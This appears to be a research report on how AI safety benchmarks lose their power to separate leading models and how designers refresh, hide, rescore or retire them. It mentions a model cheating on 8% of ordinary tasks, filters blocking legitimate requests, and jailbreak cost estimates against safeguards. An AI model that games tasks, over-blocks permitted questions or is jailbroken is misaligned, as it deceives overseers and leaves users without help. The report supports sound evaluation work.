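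Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia, Microsoft and other partners to list risks in cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The first version of its index deliberately covers only four of the 15 examples on that list: offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because so much depends on context.

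Starting with cases where people agree on the right answer is sensible, since a score means little otherwise. But developers have probably trained their models hardest to refuse these harmful prompts, so the leading models may soon score about the same on them. The adversarial test should help delay that. The omission of data privacy is a serious gap for a hospital.

For the index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters. Testing open-weight models this way is realistic for an attacker, who can choose to run them without filters, but less useful to a hospital that would add its own.

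Pairing safe prompts with unsafe ones removes the reward for blanket refusal, but it doesn't keep a test difficult. XSTest contains both kinds of prompt, and Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *XSTest* now marks it as saturated.

### Whether automated breadth adds separation

Writing thousands of items by hand is slow, so some researchers have automated the process. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used a chain of AI agents to build a benchmark in about four days, while similar benchmarks made largely by hand took more than a month. The agents started with two million harmful texts, 48% from existing datasets, 31% from language models and 21% from websites. They sorted the texts into categories, generated more for categories that had few, reworded and translated them, removed near-duplicates and filtered out easy prompts. The finished benchmark has 23,446 prompts in 265 subcategories.

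Most of this breadth comes from earlier benchmarks. The researchers first asked language models to invent the categories, but the lists changed from run to run and left gaps, so they merged the categories of three existing benchmarks instead. The merged list divides known hazards more finely but is unlikely to include a hazard that earlier designers had all overlooked. Each subcategory also has few prompts, with an average of 88, or 11 per language if they were divided equally among the benchmark's eight languages.

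To see what each agent contributed, the researchers removed them in turn and measured the gap between the safest and least safe models:

| Version of the benchmark | Prompts | Gap in safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 23,446 | 33.4 points |
| Without generated prompts | 19,885 | 31.1 points |
| Without rewording and translation | 21,368 | 32.0 points |
| Without either of these | 18,336 | 30.3 points |
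| Without removal of near-duplicates | 46,534 | 27.6 points |
| Without filtering | 69,436 | 12.7 points |

Generation, rewording and translation together added about 5,100 prompts but only 3 points of separation. Filtering removed about 46,000 prompts and more than doubled the separation. On this evidence, adding prompts in these ways mostly makes a benchmark larger, and the separation comes from removing prompts.

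The filter was bound to have a large effect because it kept only prompts that had drawn a harmful response from at least one of a randomly chosen set of models. It also tends to make the models used in the filtering look worse than equally safe models that weren't. Some prompts can pass the filter only because the judge wrongly marked a safe response as harmful. And without easy prompts, the benchmark can't test whether a model still refuses blunt requests.

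The gap between the best and worst models doesn't show whether the leaders differ. Among the 20 models with published results, the top score was 95.3% and the fifth was 89.7%, which gives a saturation index of about 0.03. The benchmark therefore separated the leaders fairly well in 2025. Phi-4-Mini, a small model, came second with 94.8%, but the benchmark has no harmless prompts, so this score doesn't show whether the model recognises danger or simply refuses a lot.

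Some of the breadth is informative. GLM-4-32B gave harmful responses to 38% of the toxicity prompts, against 11% for Llama 3.3 70B. But on socioeconomic prompts, which often call for professional advice, GLM did so for 13% and Llama for 22%. An organisation that wants a financial assistant could reasonably prefer a different model from one that runs a forum. However, this contrast appears in the benchmark's seven broadest categories, so it doesn't depend on the 265 subcategories.

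Designers can also discard whole tests from a suite. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Decision Index, which is separate from the Safety Index, it removed the safety dataset WildGuardTest because of its "high saturation". Dropping a test improves separation but can reopen a gap in coverage, so a designer should first check whether another test covers the same cells.

### What wider coverage costs

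Benchmarks leave out many cells because it is hard to say what a good response would be. For example, human annotators can't easily verify thousands of medical and legal answers, so AILuminate's standard for specialised advice ignores accuracy and checks only for a disclaimer. A response that gave a nurse the wrong dose would pass if it suggested consulting a professional, while one that gave the right dose without a disclaimer would fail. AILuminate's coverage of health advice therefore doesn't meet a hospital's needs.

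New categories also create more ways for the judge to make mistakes. To mark a response as defamatory, for example, the judge has to establish that a claim about a living person is false. Ghosh and colleagues designed their judge to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it marks many safe responses as unsafe. They consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty in the scores and note that a model's margin of error can span several grades.

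AILuminate gives its top grade, Excellent, to models with at most 0.1% unsafe responses. The other grades depend on how a model's failure rate compares with that of a reference system, which is based on two of the safest small open models. The judge makes the same kind of mistakes on both, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that this greatly reduces the effect on grades. It doesn't remove it. Suppose that the reference system's true failure rate is 0.5%, a new model's is 0.15%, and the judge wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as unsafe:

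| | New model | Reference | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 0.15% | 0.5% | 0.3 | Very Good |
| Measured failure rate | 1.15% | 1.5% | 0.77 | Good |

The errors push the ratio towards 1, so models that differ more than threefold in safety can receive the same grade. With this judge, even a perfect model would have a measured failure rate of about 1%, ten times the limit for an Excellent grade.

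Averages create a further problem because each new cell reduces the influence of the others. When MLCommons went from seven hazards to twelve, each hazard's share of an equally weighted total fell from 14% to 8%. It also changed how it calculates the overall grade. Version 0.5 used a model's worst grade on any hazard, while AILuminate pools all the responses. Suppose each hazard has 1,000 items, the reference system fails 1% of them, and a new model fails 0.5% for eleven hazards and 5% for suicide and self-harm. The new model fails 105 of the 12,000 items, or 0.9%, which earns an overall grade of Good. Its grade for suicide and self-harm alone would be Poor, and the older rule would have given it the lowest available overall grade.

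Safety scores can differ widely between hazards. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average safety score of 95.7% for misinformation but 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. The models' overall scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%.

AILuminate publishes a grade for each hazard as well as an overall grade, so a buyer can see where a system is weak. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, lists a separate result for each benchmark. In its November 2026 entry for Gemini 4 Neon, a single attack had a 5.7% chance of getting past the model's safeguards against chemical misuse and a 6.2% chance for biological misuse. The entry also reports a reward hacking rate of 8.0%, the share of ordinary tasks on which the model cheated. Because these rates measure different things, their average would have no clear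 meaning.

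## How designers keep a benchmark discriminating over time

A benchmark with good coverage at launch can still stop distinguishing between the leading models as they improve. Its designers can replace the items, keep them secret, measure something other than a pass rate, or retire the benchmark. All of these options have drawbacks, and most have little evidence to support them.

### Refreshing the items

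*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) automates most of the work of updating a benchmark. It succeeds AIR-Bench 2024, which has 314 risk categories. A program searches 16 government and policy sources for new rules. AI agents then pick out each relevant clause, check that it describes a harm that a prompt could test, and either match it to an existing category or propose a new one. People can review the results at several points, but the system can also write prompts without human review. The first update used 31 clauses to add 21 categories, including autonomous cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights.

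The designers replaced all the prompts. For each category, GPT-5.4-mini writes eight prompts in the voices of randomly chosen invented people, and the larger GPT-5.4 criticises the drafts. The designers keep five, add a version of each that appeals to an authority, and translate everything into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

They tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts, two for each of the 335 categories in each of the four languages. GPT-5.4-mini gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive response and 0 for full compliance. To see whether the new prompts were harder, the designers also ran the 2024 prompts with the same judge. These are the results in English for eight of the models:

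| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

Scores fell by an average of 0.06 across all 14 models. With 670 English prompts, chance could move a score by up to about 0.04, so changes within that range may be noise. Five models, which each fell by 0.09 or more, account for most of the average drop.

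The new prompts separate the models somewhat better. When the two models with perfect scores are left out, the gap between the best model and the fifth-best grew from 0.20 to 0.27. But the old prompts already separated those 12 models well, so the result doesn't show that a refresh can make a saturated benchmark separate models again. It also doesn't show what made the new prompts harder, because the designers changed the topics, the wording and the form of attack at once.

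### When a filter blocks every prompt

The two perfect scores reveal nothing about how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 would have responded. Their developers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model, in both the old set and the new one. If a filter blocks a share b of harmful prompts, and the model complies with a share f of those that get through, the share of unsafe responses is:

unsafe share = (1 − b) × f

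When a filter blocks 90% of a benchmark's prompts, a model that complies with half of the remaining prompts gives unsafe responses to 5% of the full set, and one that complies with 5% of them does so for 0.5%. When the filter blocks every prompt, neither model gives any unsafe responses, and harder prompts can't separate the models unless some of those prompts get past the filter.

A hospital that buys the filtered service would want to know the combined result, how the model behaves when a prompt gets through, and how often the filter blocks a nurse's legitimate question. *AIR-BENCH Live* did not measure blocks on harmless requests, but there are signs that such blocks could be common. The filters blocked every prompt even in the category for advice in heavily regulated industries, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.42 and three other models scored zero. Many requests for such advice look much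 like ordinary questions.

Another possible explanation is that the developers' systems reacted to the tester rather than to each prompt. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), a plan for maintaining AILuminate, warns that sending thousands of harmful prompts through ordinary access would trigger providers' abuse detection, so MLCommons arranges permission with providers in advance. If a provider had restricted the tester's account, it might have blocked later prompts whatever they contained. *AIR-BENCH Live* attributes the blocks to moderation of the prompts, and there is no direct evidence of a restricted account. Sending harmless prompts through the same account would help show whether it was restricted. Testers could also report the share of prompts that were blocked separately from the share that the model itself refused.

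### Comparing scores across versions

Refreshing a benchmark makes its new scores hard to compare with its old ones. Suppose that a designer keeps 200 of 1,000 items and replaces the other 800 with harder ones. An older model took the first version, and a newer model takes the second:

| | 200 kept items | 800 replaced items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, first version | 94% | 96% | 95.6% |
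| Newer model, second version | 94% | 88% | 89.2% |

The two models did equally well on the items kept in both tests, although the newer model's overall score makes it look less safe. Without those items, nobody could tell whether the models differed or only the tests did.

Designers can link two versions of a benchmark through shared items or shared test-takers, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains. *AIR-BENCH Live* kept none of the old prompts but ran the same 14 models on both sets, so its versions are linked through shared test-takers. This allows a rough comparison, but probably not a precise one. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) estimates that detecting a 10% departure from the expected relationship between two versions would take about 23 to 31 shared models. Filters blocked two of the 14 models, and the remaining 12 are well below that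 range, though the estimate relies on strong assumptions and comes from other benchmarks.

The scale used for scores also affects the link between two tests. The same paper compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 1.31 in percentages but 0.98 on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. MMLU-Pro therefore appears to widen the gaps between models when scores are percentages, but leaves them nearly unchanged on the logit scale. The choice of scale would matter a great deal for safety scores near 100%.

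If developers train on the shared items, newer models will score higher on them without being safer in general, and the link will overstate those models' safety. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a method that allows individual shared items to change over time as long as they are stable as a group, but widespread training on the shared items would shift the whole group.

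Shared items also need to match the ability of the models being tested. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed set of shared items to define a scale and then attaches new items to it. The fixed set measures a model poorly if the model is much stronger or weaker than those used to build the scale, so the method generates new items near that model's limit. In safety testing, the leading models may pass every shared item. The link between the scale and the new items would then be weakest for the models that buyers most want to compare. The best shared items are therefore difficult ones that developers haven't seen.

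AILuminate avoids part of this problem by grading each model against a reference system. If new prompts doubled both failure rates, the ratio between them would stay the same, and so would the grade, except at the top grade, which has a fixed limit. However, Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference system to get safer over time. If its failure rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, an unchanged model that fails 1% of prompts would drop from Good to Fair. The grades can therefore show how a model compares with its contemporaries, but they are a poor record of progress over several years.

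### Keeping items private

AILuminate also depends on secrecy. MLCommons drew its confidential official set and its practice set at random from the same pool. Developers can ask for the practice set, and a tenth of that set is public so that anyone can see the kind of prompts the benchmark contains. MLCommons has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. It also keeps the details of its judge secret, because a developer with a copy could filter out every response that the judge would mark as unsafe.

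Two equivalent sets make it possible to check whether a developer has trained on the practice prompts. A model that hasn't seen either set should score about the same on both. If its failure rate is about 1% and the prompts are independent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.25 percentage points, so a much better score on the practice set would be suspicious. This check can't detect a model that has learned the general style of the prompts, because both sets come from the same three suppliers.

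Private prompts also become less secret with use, because testers have to send them to the developer's model. MLCommons therefore relies partly on rules. According to Ghosh and colleagues, developers may not tune a system to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics, and even accidental violations can lead to a permanent ban.

MLCommons now wants to replace prompts according to how well they perform instead of on a fixed schedule. It plans to look for prompts that no longer separate models, that nearly every model passes, or that give almost the same results as other prompts. It would then check whether removing them had left too few prompts in a hazard category or at a level of difficulty, and commission replacements if so. People would review the responses that are hardest for the automated judge to grade. The design is sensible because it takes coverage into account when prompts are retired.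 But MLCommons was still building the first parts of the system in 2026, so there are no results yet.

The plan will also be expensive to run because it requires a steady supply of qualified writers and reviewers, agreements with AI providers, and a record of who wrote each prompt and why. A university research group would struggle to maintain all of this for one benchmark. Keeping the items secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Land and Bikel could find hundreds of suspect answer keys only because they had access to the items.

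### Scoring benchmarks for longevity

BenchRisk, a system for rating benchmarks, gives credit for secrecy and other protective practices. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 measures that could reduce those risks. They scored each benchmark on five qualities, including longevity (whether its results stay reliable over time) and comprehensiveness (whether it covers what it claims to cover).

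Each possible failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. A protective measure can reduce either number. The benchmark earns points for the reduction in risk:

points = (severity × likelihood before) − (severity × likelihood after)

One of the failures is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like and adjust a model until its score rises. This failure has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts on-demand testing, which McGregor and colleagues judge cuts the likelihood of the failure from 1 to 0.3. AILuminate therefore receives 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.56 points, while WinoGrande, a public language test without this restriction, receives none. A further measure that halved the remaining likelihood would raise the total only to 0.68, because the remaining risk is already smaller.

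The researchers add up the points for each quality and convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for some of the benchmarks that test safety or truthfulness:

| Benchmark | Longevity | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 51 |
| MLCommons version 0.5 | 21 | 48 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 5 | 26 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 4 | 43 |
| BBQ | 0 | 51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 31 |

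AILuminate had the highest longevity score of all 26 benchmarks, and the median was about 5. Its comprehensiveness score of 51 is much less impressive, because BBQ, which tests only bias, earned the same score. A benchmark can do well on this measure if its stated scope is no wider than what it tests.

The scores depend heavily on judgement. When five of the researchers separately checked which of the 196 measures BBQ had adopted, all five agreed on 117, and their overall agreement was moderate (kappa 0.53). For the published scores, a second reviewer discussed each assessment with the first until they agreed, which should remove some careless errors but not shared assumptions.

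MLCommons calls BenchRisk an independent framework, but several BenchRisk researchers also worked on AILuminate, as they disclose in their table of results. The researchers compiled their first list of failures from problems with MLCommons' version 0.5 benchmark and extended it while AILuminate's designers were trying to fix those problems, so the list probably includes an unusually large share of AILuminate's solutions. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this process could favour benchmarks they examined early. AILuminate's lead in longevity is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in practices, but the exact scores deserve little weight.

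### Whether secrecy slows saturation

McGregor and colleagues expect that most of the low-scoring benchmarks would last longer if their designers kept more of them confidential. That would raise their longevity scores, because the scoring system rewards confidentiality. Determining whether it would also slow saturation requires evidence about models' scores over time.

McGregor and colleagues looked for such evidence in seven benchmarks that were at least a year old and had a human baseline. Scores on the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, rose slowly between 2019 and mid-2024, while scores on the other six rose faster. This fits their argument, but they describe the sample as "far too small" for conclusions. ARC-AGI's puzzles may also have been harder for the models of that period.

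Keeping test items secret does not fully prevent overfitting. Entrants in the ARC-AGI competitions ran about 10,000 evaluations against the private set over four years, and the benchmark's designers suspect that this led to overfitting. An entrant who tries many versions of a system and keeps the ones that score best will gradually fit the system to the hidden puzzles, including their accidental features.

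Akhtar and colleagues found that public and private benchmarks were about equally saturated, so they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But their conference paper counts only 4 of the 60 benchmarks as private, not 8. If secrecy halved the share of benchmarks that saturate, from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks would be saturated, and secrecy would appear to have no benefit.

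Neither group chose at random which benchmarks to make private, so even larger samples of the same kind could mislead. Designers may be more likely to keep a test's items private when they expect developers to target that test. A fairer comparison would split one pool of items into public and private halves, as AILuminate does, and track many models' scores on both halves for several years.

Keeping test items private can slow only the score gains that come from exposure to those items. If models become safer in general, they will eventually pass a private test too, and nobody should want to prevent that. A better reason to keep items private is that high scores are easier to interpret, because the developer is less likely to have trained for those exact prompts.

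### Measuring cost instead of a pass rate

Since a refusal rate can't go above 100%, some evaluators measure how much effort it takes to make a model fail. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, tested the safeguards of four leading models against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", which it defines as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports these results from July:

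| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for an attack that worked in every domain |

The result for Grok 4.5 is more than 200 times lower than the estimates for the top two models. A dollar scale is also easier to relate to a real threat than a refusal rate is. A buyer can ask whether $58 would deter anyone, whereas the difference between refusal rates of 98% and 99% has no obvious practical meaning.

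But the scale does not separate the two strongest models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either, so one might cost $15,000 to break and the other $1 million. The leaderboard's ceiling therefore depends on how extensively FAR.AI searched. This ceiling is more flexible than a maximum score of 100%, because FAR.AI could raise it by searching longer or using better attacks, but each increase would cost more.

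The estimates also depend on the attacker's skill and tools. FAR.AI assumes a low-effort attacker, and it found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models when experts took part. Cheaper AI could lower the cost of finding an attack even if the safeguards stayed the same, so testers would have to retest old models with new tools to compare them fairly with newer ones. FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as a floor and warns that a good result does not certify a model as secure. The leaderboard doesn't cover long conversations with vulnerable users or other everyday harms, so a hospital could use it only as one part of an assessment.

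A similar approach can help with dangerous-capability tests. The security company Armadin wants new cyber benchmarks to measure how much effort or money an attack takes, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). The two Astra models both succeeded in every completed run on the Zero Energy network, but their costs still differed. In this kind of test, a low cost is the worrying result.

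### Comparing how models solve the same tasks

Two models may pass the same item in very different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether those differences can still reveal which model is more capable. It used transcripts, which are the full records of models' reasoning, messages and tool use.

Researchers simulated saturation using past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they counted an item as saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all solved it. They then tried to predict how capable newer models were on the remaining, harder items, using only transcripts in which the models had solved the saturated ones. Because every transcript showed a success, the predictions could not rely on whether a model passed or failed.

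The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and decides which one suggests greater ability. The table gives the average squared error of its predictions for 16 models. The baseline predicts that every new model will be as capable as the average older one:

| Domain | Baseline error | Pairwise judging error |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
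| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Average | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the average squared error 5.27-fold, which means the typical prediction error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to about 0.5. That would be accurate enough to tell a strong model from a mediocre one, but not to rank two close competitors. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

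The baseline is also easy to beat. New models are usually better than old ones, so a forecast that added the typical six-month improvement would be a tougher baseline. Still, pairwise judging did much better than the other ways of using the transcripts, such as measuring their length or scoring them one at a time, so it seems to capture something useful.

The method failed badly when a new kind of model appeared. In early 2025, developers released the first models in the study that reasoned at length before answering. For mathematics, the average squared error was 0.24 for three conventional models but 6.20 for five reasoning models, because the judge underestimated the reasoning models by two to three units of ability. Hiding their reasoning reduced the error only to 3.37. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten earlier and later tests in mathematics and science.

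When evaluators test whether a model could help with an attack, underestimating its abilities is more dangerous than overestimating them. Accurate assessment also matters most for unusual new models. Evaluators could compare transcripts to get early warning of a large improvement that a saturated test doesn't show, but it would be unwise to treat a reassuring result as proof that there has been none.

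Another limitation is that many developers don't release their models' reasoning. Removing the reasoning from transcripts raised the error from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding. Even so, pairwise judging without reasoning beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding.

The study concerns capability, and its method may not work for refusals. A judge can compare the many decisions in two solutions to a coding task, but two refusals to write a phishing email may be nearly identical. The method might work better for long conversations or agent tasks, where one model may stop at the first sign of danger and another only at the last moment. Researchers would have to test whether such differences predict unsafe behaviour on harder items.

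### Reporting, revising and retiring a benchmark

None of these remedies will keep a benchmark useful indefinitely, so designers also need rules for noticing when it has stopped working. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish margins of error, the spread of scores among the top models and a measure of how compressed those scores are. They also want designers to decide in advance when they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark. A public rule makes it harder to keep an old test in use out of pride or because people still cite it.

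A rule for when to revise a benchmark needs a numerical threshold. Designers could, for example, promise a revision after two successive rounds in which a statistical test at the 95% confidence level fails to distinguish the first-ranked model from the fifth-ranked. They would also need to state the smallest difference they want to detect and include enough items to detect it. A 100-item benchmark would miss a true gap between 99% and 95% more than half the time, so designers who found no difference should add items rather than conclude that the models are equally safe.

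San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven reasons to withdraw a benchmark and distinguish between partial withdrawal, which repairs or removes the faulty parts, and full withdrawal. They suggest these remedies for five of the seven:

| Problem | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| Models have memorised some items | Remove the leaked items |
| The mix of items or answers is unbalanced | Resample to restore the balance |
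| Answer keys contain errors | Correct a few errors; withdraw the affected part or the whole benchmark if there are many |
| The task no longer matters | Withdraw the benchmark |
| The benchmark rests on an assumption that no longer holds | Withdraw the benchmark |

The other two reasons are saturation and gradual changes in the meaning of a task or its labels. San Joaquin and colleagues don't say what score makes a benchmark saturated, and they leave exact thresholds for all seven problems to later work.

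The right response to a saturated safety test depends on how the test is used. Designers could withdraw SimpleSafetyTests from rankings, for example, but keep it as a minimum check on new models. This fits San Joaquin and colleagues' proposal to keep separate lists of withdrawn benchmarks for different contexts. Dangerous-capability tests need a stricter rule. Once such a test is saturated, developers should stop citing it as evidence that a model falls short of some higher level of danger.

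Their framework divides withdrawal into three stages: assessing the benchmark, publishing a report that explains the decision and how to interpret past results, and notifying the benchmark's users. The report should name a replacement if one exists. Each version of a benchmark should have its own permanent identifier, so that readers can tell which version produced a score.

A benchmark's designers are usually best placed to notice its problems, but they may have abandoned it or want to protect their earlier work. Companies also have little reason to give up a test that makes their models look good. San Joaquin and colleagues would therefore also let governments, industry groups and public-interest organisations withdraw a benchmark, with an independent review board and a right of appeal. They suggest that the EU's AI Office maintain a list for safety-critical tests and set a deadline for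 developers to update their published results. There is no evidence yet on whether such lists would change what developers report.

AILuminate requires developers who publish results from an old version to label them obsolete and warn readers not to rely on them when judging safety or making decisions. Developers may rerun an old version only for internal work or for scientific papers that also report results from the current one. Ghosh and colleagues say that MLCommons can respond to violations with public corrections, limits on the use of its trademarks and bans from the benchmark. Those penalties matter mainly to developers who want an AILuminate grade, and the operators of a benchmark without a well-known name or a private test set would have less to withhold.
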